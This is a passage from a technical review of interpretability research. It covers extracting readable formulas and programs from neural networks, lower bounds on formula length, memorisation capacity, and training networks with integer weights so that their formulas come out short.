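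With the best available program for each head, the mean score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. Because each row of attention weights adds up to 1, a score of 69% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place, and 79% corresponds to about 88%. The fourth model, BERT, did worse. It reads in both directions, so each token can attend to more positions.

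### Whose program fits best

The best program for a head can be one that Claude wrote for a different head in the same model, and it nearly always is. Hayes and colleagues give the comparison for two models:

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 |
| Mean score of the program written for the head | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Mean score of the best program for the head | 0.61 | 0.67 |
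| Heads for which another head's program fits better | 95.8% | 99.9% |

(The means for the best programs are lower here than the 69% and 74% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

In TinyLlama, only one head out of 704 was fit best by its own program, about as many as random assignment would produce. Some of the programs are probably near-duplicates, so another head's program could fit slightly better, but that can't explain a rise in score from 0.28 to 0.67. The good scores therefore come mostly from searching a large collection of plausible attention patterns, and much less from Claude's analysis of a particular head. The best-fitting program can still describe the head correctly, since it has to fit the head on new text, but asking Claude once for a program is not a reliable way to find out what a head does.

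### Replacing heads and deleting them

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the head's matrix with the program's in the running model. They left the rest of the head unchanged, including the weights that determine what information it passes on. They started with the heads that the programs fit best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, average perplexity on the children's stories rose by as little as 16%. With programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of the heads had been replaced.

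Deleting the same heads is a stricter comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had visibly different effects only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads in the order are mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their attention on the first token and contribute little. "Attend to the first token" is an accurate program for such a head, but the model works almost as well without the head.

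The same problem affects the results on question answering. The models kept their accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced by programs, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting heads did about as little damage as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity of GPT-2 and Llama-3B is better evidence, because there the programs preserve something that deletion removes. Tan and colleagues' equations for feed-forward layers were likewise only modestly better than removing the layers.

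### Fillers and roles

An attention matrix shows where information comes from but not how the activations store it. To represent a sentence, a network must do more than add up one vector (a list of numbers) for each word, which is the simplest proposal, because otherwise "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a solution that Paul Smolensky, a co-author, published in 1990. His solution represents a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject, verb or object. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of numbers for the pair.

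In a minimal example, the fillers are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the roles are first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). The pair "CA" becomes 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3). Without the roles, both pairs would add up to 4.

A real network has no reason to keep its numbers in such a tidy arrangement, so the full equation allows them to be stretched, rotated and shifted:

```
activations ≈ W(f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + …) + b
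```

Researchers choose the roles in advance. A training procedure called DISCOVER then finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b that bring the equation's output closest to the recorded activations. Finally, the researchers feed that output to the rest of the network and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small recurrent networks that reverse a list of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends, the equation worked in at least 99.98% of cases in all ten networks. Roles based on the neighbouring letters did worse, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 of the positional roles, so the fit doesn't depend only on how many numbers DISCOVER can adjust.

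### From seven language models to one

The next experiment used seven language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. McCoy and colleagues examined each model's activations for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, assuming that these summarise the text before it. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from those activations, then gave it the equation's output in their place. From that output, the decoder reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and lists about as accurately as from the real activations.

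On more complex sentences, the decoder did better with the equation than with the activations the equation approximates. In the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real activations and 96% from the equation. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model stores the words and positions in a noisy form, and that the equation removes the noise. That is plausible, but it also means that the equation is not fully faithful, since on at least a quarter of the sentences the decoder succeeds with the equation and fails with the real activations.

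This experiment also can't show that the language models use the structure, because the decoders were new. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the equation inside GPT-OSS on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code and turning active sentences into passive ones. In all 25 layers, they replaced the activations for every question token that varied with values from the equation, then let the model produce its answer. The roles that worked best treat each token as a record of itself and everything before it, arranged by position in the problem. With these roles, average accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the model's own.

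### Editing an activation

If the activations are sums of filler-role pairs, replacing one pair should change the model's answer in a predictable way. To turn −2 + 3·(−4) into −2 + 8·(−4), we subtract the equation's vector for "3 as the second number" and add the one for "8 as the second number". The answer should change from −14 to −34. Edits like this worked 97.8% of the time.

Edits can also move a word. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues removed "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing a word's own activations was usually enough to change its identity, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited the later tokens, which suggests that the model spreads information about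 structure across the sentence.

A good fit doesn't prove that the network combines fillers with roles, because it could instead have an unrelated vector for each pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues built an artificial network that works this way, and the equation fitted it well. But when they left some pairs out of DISCOVER's training, the equation failed on those pairs, because the missing vectors couldn't be predicted from the others. On the real models, the equation usually succeeded on the left-out pairs. The main exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small letter networks.

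### How many numbers the equation hides

The equation fits on one line because W stands for a large table of numbers. For the networks that reverse letters, the published dimensions imply that the equation has about 26,600 fitted numbers, nearly all of them in W. The part of the network it replaces has about 15,000. A plain table with a separate vector for every letter in every role would need about 35,000.

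For GPT-OSS, a filler vector has 100 numbers and a role vector has 50, so their product has 5,000. W converts these 5,000 numbers into 2,880 activations, so it contains 14.4 million numbers. Each layer has its own W, for a total of 360 million numbers per task, not counting the filler and role vectors. This total is less than 2% of the model's parameters, but it covers only one narrow type of question. All six tasks also follow fixed rules and need almost no stored facts, and facts are much harder to compress than rules.

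A person can read the list of pairs, such as "polite: adjective of the object", but not W. The pairs describe how the model organizes its input, but not how it computes −11 from 7 + (−6)·3. McCoy and colleagues leave open how a network builds these activations and how its later steps use them. Their equation describes a data format, and a program for the task would have to be extracted separately.

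### Language models that read weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave network weights directly to a language model instead of using an extraction procedure. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain text, without running any code, and answered that the game was Breakout.

Other experiments gave Astra more help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the summary makes them look like a single ability. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted them by the strength of their evidence. The main results, from their two accounts, are:

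| Task | Size of network | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 weights | none | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 24,000 | none | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | one recorded failure | from 0 of 256 successes to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Find the copying heads in small language models | 7.2 million | Python | exact match in 3 of 3 models |
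| Pick out the model trained to flatter users | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 correct |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python, up to 16 test texts | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python, 50 forward passes | from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 |

The results for naming games and shapes are based on seven answers, and the game networks were unusually easy to read. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) points out that each input corresponded to a grid square and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heat map, which for Breakout shows the agent confined to a row at the bottom, like a paddle. The task doesn't require a frontier model either. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave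 the same prompts to a model on a laptop, which identified three of the games after 46 to 65 minutes each.

The evidence for the improvement to Qwen is much stronger. Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, and Astra traced this to one direction in the activations that two layers produce. Astra removed that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Maier notes that this removed an obstacle but did not add mathematical ability. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have used the same approach.

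Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique. It pushes the activations in a fixed direction d, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. If x stands for a layer's current activations and y for its output, the edit has the form

```
new y = y − (s·x)·d
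```

where s·x is a weighted sum. This is an explicit equation that anyone can test, but it describes the change to Qwen and not what Qwen's layers compute.

"Breakout, 99% confident" is even further from a formula. It doesn't predict the network's move in any position, so we can't measure its fidelity or use it to replace the network. It would also be true of both a good Breakout player and a bad one. A verbal reading becomes a formula only when it is specific enough to run. For example, "Move the paddle to where the ball will land" could be written as code and compared with the network's moves on thousands of positions.

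Astra used the same rule in another experiment, writing the weights of a Breakout network from scratch. The network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for one that Takehi and colleagues had trained in the usual way for 500 million steps. This is the reverse of extraction, because Astra started with the program and translated it into weights. Maier points out that the experiment lacks an obvious comparison with the same rule written as ordinary code.

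## Why extracted formulas grow so large

Extracted formulas grow large for several reasons. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules for exclusive-or, and the diagram of a small digit network has 28,735 edges. Some causes lie in the notation and disappear with a better one, but others come from what the network has learned and remain in any notation. We can count the effect of each cause in small examples.

### A missing operator

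A neuron might have 21 yes-or-no inputs, all with weight 1, and turn on when at least 11 of them are on. As an M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of 21" has 21 literals. As a DNF, it becomes an "or" over every possible set of 11 inputs, a construction given in *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021). There are 352,716 such sets, and each becomes a term with 11 literals, so the formula has 3,879,876 literals. For "at least 12 of 23", the DNF has 1,352,078 terms.

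No DNF for this neuron can be shorter. When exactly 11 inputs are on, the neuron is on, so some term must be true. If that term left out one of the 11, it would stay true after we switched that input off, even though the neuron would be off with only ten inputs on. The term must therefore contain all 11, and every set of 11 needs its own term. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) credits Quine (1954) with the general result that if each variable can push the answer in only one direction, the shortest DNF consists of all the terms that cannot lose a literal. Every on-off neuron is a function of this kind, because each of its weights is either positive or negative.

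Parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are active, is just as bad. If a term left out one input, flipping that input would change the parity but not the term's value. Every term must therefore mention all the inputs, as Xu shows, so it covers only one input pattern. With 16 inputs, half of the 65,536 patterns are odd, so the DNF has 32,768 terms of 16 literals each.

| Function | DNF | "And", "or" and "not", nested freely | With the right operator |
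|---|---|---|---|
| At least 11 of 21 | 3,879,876 literals | more than 121 | 21 (M-of-N) |
| Parity of 16 | 524,288 literals | 256 | 16 (exclusive-or) |

The figure of 121 is a lower bound from *A Stronger LP Bound for Formula Size Lower Bounds via Clique Constraints* (2009). *Upper bounds for the formula size of the majority function* (2012) constructs nested formulas whose length grows roughly as n^4.54 for n inputs. The DNF grows exponentially, so it soon becomes longer than these nested formulas.

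Adding an operator can shorten a formula, but it helps only if the reader already understands the operator, as most people understand "at least 11 of 21". An operator for "this weighted sum exceeds that number" would fit every neuron on one line, but that line would contain the neuron's weights, the same weights the extraction started with.

### Copies made by substitution

The parity formula has 256 literals because it repeats each input. Without an exclusive-or operator, the exclusive-or of two inputs uses each of them twice. The formula for the parity of 16 inputs combines them in eight pairs, then combines the eight results in four pairs, and so on for four levels. Each level doubles the number of copies, so every input appears 2⁴ = 16 times, for a total of 16 × 16 = 256 literals. In general, if a formula uses each of its inputs twice, nesting it L levels deep produces 2^L copies of each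 original input.

Both versions use 15 exclusive-or operations, but the order in which they combine the inputs greatly affects the formula's size. Adding one input at a time, as in the earlier chain of exclusive-ors, puts x1 under 15 levels instead of four, so x1 appears 32,768 times and the whole formula has 98,302 literals.

Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that any formula for the parity of n inputs built from "and", "or" and "not" needs at least n² literals, so 256 is the minimum for 16 inputs. Hella and Väänänen (2012) prove this again in *The Size of a Formula as a Measure of Complexity*, using a two-player game. Two input patterns are neighbours if they differ in one position, so every pattern has 16 neighbours, all of the opposite parity. The proof gives the task of separating odd patterns from even ones a difficulty of 16 × 16 = 256. An "and" or an "or" splits a task into two smaller ones,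 and Hella and Väänänen show that their difficulties always add up to at least the original. A single literal can only separate a pattern from the one neighbour that differs in that literal's position, so it can't finish a task whose difficulty exceeds 1. The formula therefore needs at least 256 literals.

Substitution copies even more in fully connected networks. A network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 30,100 weights. Each input reaches the output along 100³ = 1,000,000 paths, and substitution writes out every path separately. Even if each neuron's formula contained each of its inputs only once, the final formula would have 100 million literals, unless the shared parts were named and referred to by name instead of copied.

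### Large weights

The procedure for turning a clipped neuron into a Łukasiewicz formula removes one unit of weight at a time. Each removal adds one literal and leaves two smaller neurons to translate. A neuron with one unit of weight needs at most one literal, so two units need at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, three need at most 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and so on. Zhang and Bölcskei use this argument to prove that the formula has at most 2^m − 1 literals, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

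The actual length is often below the bound, because many of the smaller neurons turn out to be constant. For example, σ(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) becomes

```
((x2 ⊙ x3) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x2 ⊕ x3)
```

This formula has five literals, while the bound is seven. For inputs of 0 and 1, it means "at least 2 of 3". If all m weights are 1 and the bias is −k, for k from 0 to m − 1, counting only the neurons that are not constant gives a length of exactly C(m+1, k+1) − 1, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The vote among 21 inputs is σ(x1 + … + x21 − 10), so its formula has C(22, 11) − 1 = 705,431 literals. That is about a third of the bound and less than a fifth of the DNF's length, but still too long for anyone to read.

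A weight of 5 counts as much towards m as five inputs with a weight of 1. Fractional weights make m larger still, because the version of the algorithm for rational weights first scales them up to integers. A clipped neuron with the weights 4.1, 3.9, 3.6, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes ten slices, each with an m of 121, and the bound for one slice has 37 digits.

Splitting ReLU neurons also increases m. A ReLU neuron with 100 inputs between 0 and 1, all with weight 1, becomes 100 clipped neurons, each of which keeps the original neuron's weight in the next layer. If a neuron in that layer takes input from ten such ReLU neurons with weights of 1 or −1, its m rises from 10 to 1,000 and its bound from 1,023 to about 2^1000.

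These bounds apply to one procedure and don't prove that a long formula is necessary. For neurons with a single input, Zhang and Bölcskei cite a procedure by Aguzzoli whose formulas grow only with the square of the weight.

### Many linear pieces

A method that translates a network's linear pieces one by one produces a longer formula when the network has more pieces. Zhang and Bölcskei compare methods on a sawtooth built from the function g(x) = (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding g's output into another copy of g gives two teeth, and a chain of s copies gives a sawtooth with 2^s linear pieces, each with slope 2^s or −2^s.

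Two older methods start from a list of the function's linear pieces. The Schauder hat method builds the function as a sum of small triangular peaks and translates each peak into a formula. The hyperplane method extends each piece to a full line, clips it between 0 and 1, translates it into a formula, and joins the formulas with minimum and maximum operations. The formula from Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm depends on which network computes the sawtooth.

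| Method | Length of the formula | With s = 4 (16 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Network algorithm, deep network | exactly 4^s | 256 |
| Schauder hats | at least of the order of 2^(s+1) | 32 |
| Hyperplanes | at least of the order of 8^s | 4,096 |
| Network algorithm, one hidden layer | of the order of 2^(2^(s+1)) | 4.3 billion |

Only the first row is an exact length, since the others leave out constant factors. The limit for Schauder hats is also very loose. When Zhang and Bölcskei ran the methods, both older methods produced much longer formulas than the deep network did.

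The two networks compute the same function but represent it differently. The deep one applies g s times in succession, and since g uses its input four times, substitution gives 4^s literals. The shallow one has 2^s hidden neurons, each with a weight of 2^s, so large weights cause exponential growth in both layers. Even the deep network's formula may not be the shortest, but any Łukasiewicz formula for the sawtooth needs at least 2^s literals, because the sawtooth has a slope of 2^s and the connectives ⊕ and ⊙ can at most add the slopes of their two parts. For s = 10, this lower bound is 1,024 literals, compared with 1,048,576 from the deep network.

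The number of pieces alone is a poor guide to a formula's length, though. Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random one-variable formulas with 4 to 14 literals, 500 of each length, and the number of breakpoints did not consistently grow with the length. When they turned each formula into a deep network and extracted it again, the result was almost as short as the original. This suggests that extraction can recover a short formula when the network's layout encodes one. But these networks were built from formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a layout.

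### Most functions have no short formula

Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by a counting argument, that most functions are complicated however they are written. A function of n yes-or-no inputs gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the 2ⁿ input patterns, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions. Hella and Väänänen calculate that formulas with at most m literals can express at most 2^m·(n+2)^(2m) of them. With 20 inputs and 100,000 literals, that limit is about 2^992,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions, so fewer than one function in 2^56,000 has a formula that short.

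Sharing repeated parts doesn't help much. Shannon's own result is for circuits, where any number of later operations can reuse the output of an earlier one. Nearly all functions of n inputs still need about 2ⁿ/n operations, or around 52,000 for 20 inputs. Lupanov proved in 1958 that this many are also enough for every function, and Xu gives both proofs.

A network can have a much shorter exact description than Shannon's argument might suggest. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 16,000 bits in total, so such networks can compute at most 2^16,000 functions, a vanishing fraction of all functions of 20 inputs. They cannot compute the functions for which Shannon's argument rules out short formulas. The chip that runs a network is a circuit of simple logical operations, so an exact description with named parts always exists, and its length is roughly proportional to the number of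 weights. The argument does rule out a set of operators that makes every function short, and it applies fully to a network large enough to have stored an arbitrary table of answers.

### Mistakes and duplicated inputs

An exact formula has to reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose a network with ten yes-or-no inputs has learned the rule "x1 and x2", except that it wrongly outputs no for one of the 1,024 input patterns, when all ten inputs are on. The exact formula is then "x1 and x2 and not (x3 and x4 and ... and x10)", which has ten literals. As a DNF, it needs eight terms of three literals, one for each input from x3 to x10 that could be off. The two-literal rule agrees with the network on 99.9% of the patterns, so the DNF uses 22 more literals just to reproduce one error.

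An error in the other direction can lengthen the formula more. If a network with 256 input pixels wrongly outputs yes for one pattern, and no for every pattern that differs from it in one pixel, the DNF needs an extra term with all 256 literals.

Duplicated inputs lengthen a formula even when the network makes no mistakes. For example, a network might take a majority vote among five sensors that report the same fact and always agree. A formula that uses only one sensor matches the network on every input that can occur. A formula that matches it on all 32 combinations of sensor values must express "at least 3 of 5", whose DNF has ten terms and 30 literals. The extra literals describe what the network would do if the sensors disagreed. That may be useful if, for instance, a sensor breaks, but it doesn't help a reader understand what the network does with ordinary data.

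### Trained networks are not the worst case

Parity, sawtooths and random tables are extreme examples, and a natural reply is that training doesn't produce such functions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, tested a version of this reply. They counted activation regions, which are sets of inputs on which the same neurons are on. Within each region the network is linear. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, as the sawtooth shows. But for networks with random weights, under mild conditions, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number per unit of volume is at most about

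```
(T × number of neurons)^d / d!
```

where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in this limit.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained small networks with three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total. Along a line through the space of handwritten-digit images, they found roughly 96 regions. A network with the same layers could be set up by hand to have 32³ = 32,768 regions along a line, by making each layer a sawtooth with 32 straight segments. In a plane, the expected number is 96²/2 = 4,608, and the networks started near it. Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number by making networks memorise random labels, a task for which having many regions is useful. The count rose only slightly, and never by more than a small constant factor.

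This is good evidence that training doesn't find sawtooths, but weaker evidence that the formulas will be short, because the low counts are only for lines and planes. A digit image has more pixels (784) than the network has neurons (96), so the theorem's limit is 2^96. That is no restriction, because 96 neurons have only 2^96 possible on-off patterns. A formula that lists the regions of the whole input space could still be far too long to use.

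In a more recent reply, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) analyze one input at a time instead of counting regions. (This is Quanshi Zhang, not the Zhang of the Łukasiewicz algorithm.) They divide the input into a few parts, such as words or image patches, hide every possible combination of parts, and record the network's output each time. They then explain the outputs as a sum of interactions. An AND interaction adds a fixed number when all the parts in some set are visible. An OR interaction adds a fixed number when at least one of them is visible.

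For example, suppose a network scores how positive a review is. If "good" adds 2 to the score, and "not" and "good" together add −5, the explanation is

```
score = 2·[good is visible] − 5·[not and good are both visible]
```

The score is then −3 for "not good" and 2 when "not" is hidden. The fitting procedure looks for the set of interactions with the smallest total size that reproduces every output within a small tolerance.

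With ten parts, there are 2^11 possible interactions. An average of 10.2 to 79.1 of them had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The models included image classifiers, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models did not need more interactions. The sum of only the 100 strongest interactions still matched the outputs with an R² of 0.997.

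Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of noticeable interactions when two conditions hold. Both concern the network's average output when exactly k parts are visible:

1. **Monotonicity:** the average rises as k increases.
2. **Smoothness:** the rise from one k to the next changes only gradually. Formally, the second difference of the averages is at most C/n, where n is the number of parts and C is a constant.

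The limit also depends on how far positive and negative interactions cancel out, which the theory doesn't determine. Zhang and colleagues measured the cancellation and found it moderate in most cases. The functions at the start of this section illustrate the two conditions. If all the inputs are on and we reveal them one by one, parity alternates between 1 and 0, which violates both. "At least 11 of 21" stays at 0 for the first ten inputs and then jumps to 1, which is not smooth unless C is at least 21. Zhang and colleagues report that most real inputs to real networks satisfy both conditions, so near these inputs the networks behave unlike our worst cases.

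The formula covers only one input and its 1,024 partly hidden versions, so a new input needs a new formula. The formulas share some interactions. For photographs of people with glasses, a list of 100 common interactions covered 83.0% of the noticeable ones in each image, and for models of motorbikes it covered 68.7%. The researchers chose in advance which parts of each input could be hidden. In the images, they divided a feature map into 25 blocks, chose the ten most active, and left the other 15 visible throughout. Each additional part doubles the number of times they must run the network, so they can't use every pixel. Zhang and colleagues describe the interactions as a way of viewing the network that is not fully equivalent to the function it computes.

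Their results also support the claim that some of a formula's length comes from noise. They trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and checked which interactions appeared in both. The copies shared over 70% of the total effect of interactions involving a single part, but about a third of the effect of those involving six. When a network began to overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of its training data, the interactions that grew were those with many parts. An exact formula would have to include these, although much of their effect is specific to one training set.

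### Facts that do not compress

A formula can be short where a network has learned a rule, because one rule can replace a million examples that follow it. Memorised facts such as telephone numbers follow no such rule. If a network has stored a million unrelated numbers, an exact formula for it must contain them in some form.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store in this way. They trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each sequence contained 704 bits and no pattern to learn. A model that has memorised a sequence gives each token a high probability, which allows the sequence to be compressed into fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. As the dataset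 grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 such sequences.

A network with a billion parameters, filled to capacity with random data, would hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. An exact formula for the network would let us recover that data. Random data has no shorter description, so the formula would also need about 450 megabytes in any notation. As plain text at 3,000 characters a page, that is 150,000 pages. In a formula with 1,000 variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", each literal carries at most about 14 bits, so the formula would need at least 250 million literals. The network's weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so even the shortest possible formula would be only about four and a half times smaller.

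The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter varies with the setup. Morris and colleagues got averages of 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter with a different family of transformers and random labels. That figure would reduce the 450 megabytes to 100. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of weights added to an existing language model. Training may not find the best way to store the data, so such measurements are lower limits on capacity. For a formula, though, the relevant quantity is how much a particular network has stored, which can be anything from zero up to its capacity.

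The bound therefore applies only to a network that is full of unrelated facts, and only to a formula that reproduces all of them. A billion-parameter network that computes the parity of 16 inputs still has a formula with 16 literals. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity. With more data, the models memorise less of it and rely more on general patterns, some of which may have short formulas.

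However, a language model's general knowledge also includes many facts that no rule can supply, such as birthdays and capital cities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that language models can store about 2 bits of made-up facts per parameter. An approximate formula may leave out memorized facts, and so may an exact formula for a task that doesn't use them. The arithmetic problems and syllogisms that McCoy and colleagues studied don't use them, so the size of a model's memory sets no lower limit on the length of a formula for those tasks.

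## Training networks so that their formulas come out short

Ordinary training does nothing to keep formulas short, but someone who can still choose or retrain the network can remove some of the causes of length before extracting a formula. The most thorough methods train a network that is itself the formula, so there is no conversion error, but the network is less accurate or requires more computation.

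### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

A neuron's Łukasiewicz formula can grow exponentially with its weights. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, therefore trains networks of clipped neurons whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron has p weights of 1 and n weights of −1. Its bias then decides what it computes:

- With a bias of 1 − p, it is the "and" of its inputs, with a "not" on each input whose weight is −1.
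- With a bias of n, it is the "or" of the same literals.

The neuron σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1), which took two rounds of rewriting in the earlier example, has p = 2 and a bias of −1, so we can write it directly as x1 ⊙ ¬x2 ⊙ x3. A neuron of this kind with m non-zero weights needs only m literals, whereas the general procedure allows up to 2^m − 1.

Integer weights alone don't guarantee that a neuron computes a pure "and" or "or". A neuron with m non-zero weights has m integer biases that give a non-constant output, and only two of them produce a pure "and" or "or". With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1, for example, the neuron outputs 1 on binary inputs exactly when at least two of them are 1. Leandro's method splits such a neuron into two-input neurons in every possible way and keeps the split whose outputs are closest to the original. For the example neuron, this gives an approximate formula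 with three literals, while Zhang and Bölcskei's procedure gives an exact formula with five.

When a neuron has exactly two inputs, both of its useful biases give a connective. Leandro uses this fact to build deeper networks out of residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. The neuron that does the adding has two weights of 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an "and", a bias of 0 makes it an "or", and any other integer makes it constant. This holds for any weights inside the layer, as long as the layer's outputs stay between 0 and 1. However, it guarantees only that the neurons doing the adding are readable, and the layers between them can still be hard to read.

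Leandro compares three ways of getting the weights to integers:

1. **Levenberg–Marquardt** uses an estimate of the error's curvature to take large steps, and a smooth function gradually pulls the weights towards whole numbers. It can settle on a solution that is nowhere near one.
2. **Straight-through estimation** keeps a fractional copy of each weight but runs the network on a rounded one, with everything between −⅓ and ⅓ rounded to 0. Each update changes the fractional copy as if there were no rounding.
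3. **Proximal regularisation** trains normally for 65% of the time, then adds two penalties. One is the sum of |w|, which pushes weights to 0. The other is the sum of w²(1 − w²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and positive in between.

### Two showcase formulas and the averages behind them

The MONK problems are artificial datasets about robots with six attributes, such as body shape and jacket colour. There are 432 possible robots, and the test set contains all of them. On the third problem, MONK-3, one Levenberg–Marquardt trial with a residual block reached integer weights after six iterations and gave the formula

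```
¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour)
```

The formula has two literals and classifies 97.2% of the test set correctly. The two names presumably stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket, since that reading gives exactly this accuracy.

Leandro puts the remaining 2.8% down to noise in the labels. The dataset's documentation, however, places the noise in the training set. It also gives the true rule, which has two clauses: the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal. The formula is the clause about blue jackets and octagonal bodies, and the clause about swords is missing. That clause matters only for robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. There are 12 of them, which is 2.8% of 432. So the formula is a good approximation to the rule, and the error is the part it left out. (The residual block contributed nothing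 here. Both inputs to its "and" were the same value y, and y ⊙ y equals y on zeros and ones.)

The other showcase is a formula for diagnosing heart disease, which came from a trial with proximal regularisation. After moving the "not" signs inwards, it is

```
(pressure ⊕ depression ⊕ vessels) ⊙ (¬heart_rate ⊕ vessels ⊕ no_symptoms)
```

Training reduced 22 inputs to five, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1: resting blood pressure, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, the number of narrowed vessels, the maximum heart rate, and whether the patient is recorded as having no symptomatic chest pain. One healthy patient has a blood pressure of 0.27, a heart rate of 0.79 and zeros for the other three inputs. A doctor could check the output by hand. The brackets give 0.27 and 0.21, which add up to less than 1, so the output is 0.

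Leandro reports that the formula is right for 85.0% of the test patients, which conflicts with the paper's own averages. Over ten trials on this dataset, proximal regularisation had a mean accuracy of 60.0% and a standard deviation of zero, so none of the trials can have reached 85%. The paper also counts 61 patients, 37 of them healthy, but the 85.0% accuracy and the reported share of healthy patients classified correctly (83.3%) both fit 60 patients with 36 healthy. With those numbers, a formula that classified every patient as healthy would score exactly 60.0%, the same as the reported mean.

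The averages for the other datasets are also much less impressive than the showcases. This table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten trials, with the score for always guessing the commoner class in the test set:

| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt with residual blocks | Straight-through | Proximal | Commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 57.0 ± 13.5% | 60.7 ± 10.1% | 60.0 ± 0% | about 60% |
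| MONK-1 | 56.5 ± 21.8% | 60.0 ± 12.5% | 55.8 ± 12.5% | 50.0% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 ± 24.3% | 70.4 ± 7.0% | 67.1 ± 0% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 ± 21.2% | 63.2 ± 16.1% | 47.2 ± 0% | 52.8% |

On heart disease, no method beat guessing by a meaningful margin. On MONK-3, proximal regularisation gave every robot the same answer, the less common one, in all ten trials. Leandro attributes this to the penalty on |w|, which can delete useful weights before the other penalty stabilises them.

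A simpler test, with data generated from known formulas, supports the same conclusion. Levenberg–Marquardt recovered a three-literal formula in one of ten trials and a four-literal formula in five. Finding a short exact formula therefore depends on luck with the starting weights. Anyone using the method should plan on many runs and choose among them using data kept separate from the final test.

### A penalty on using many inputs

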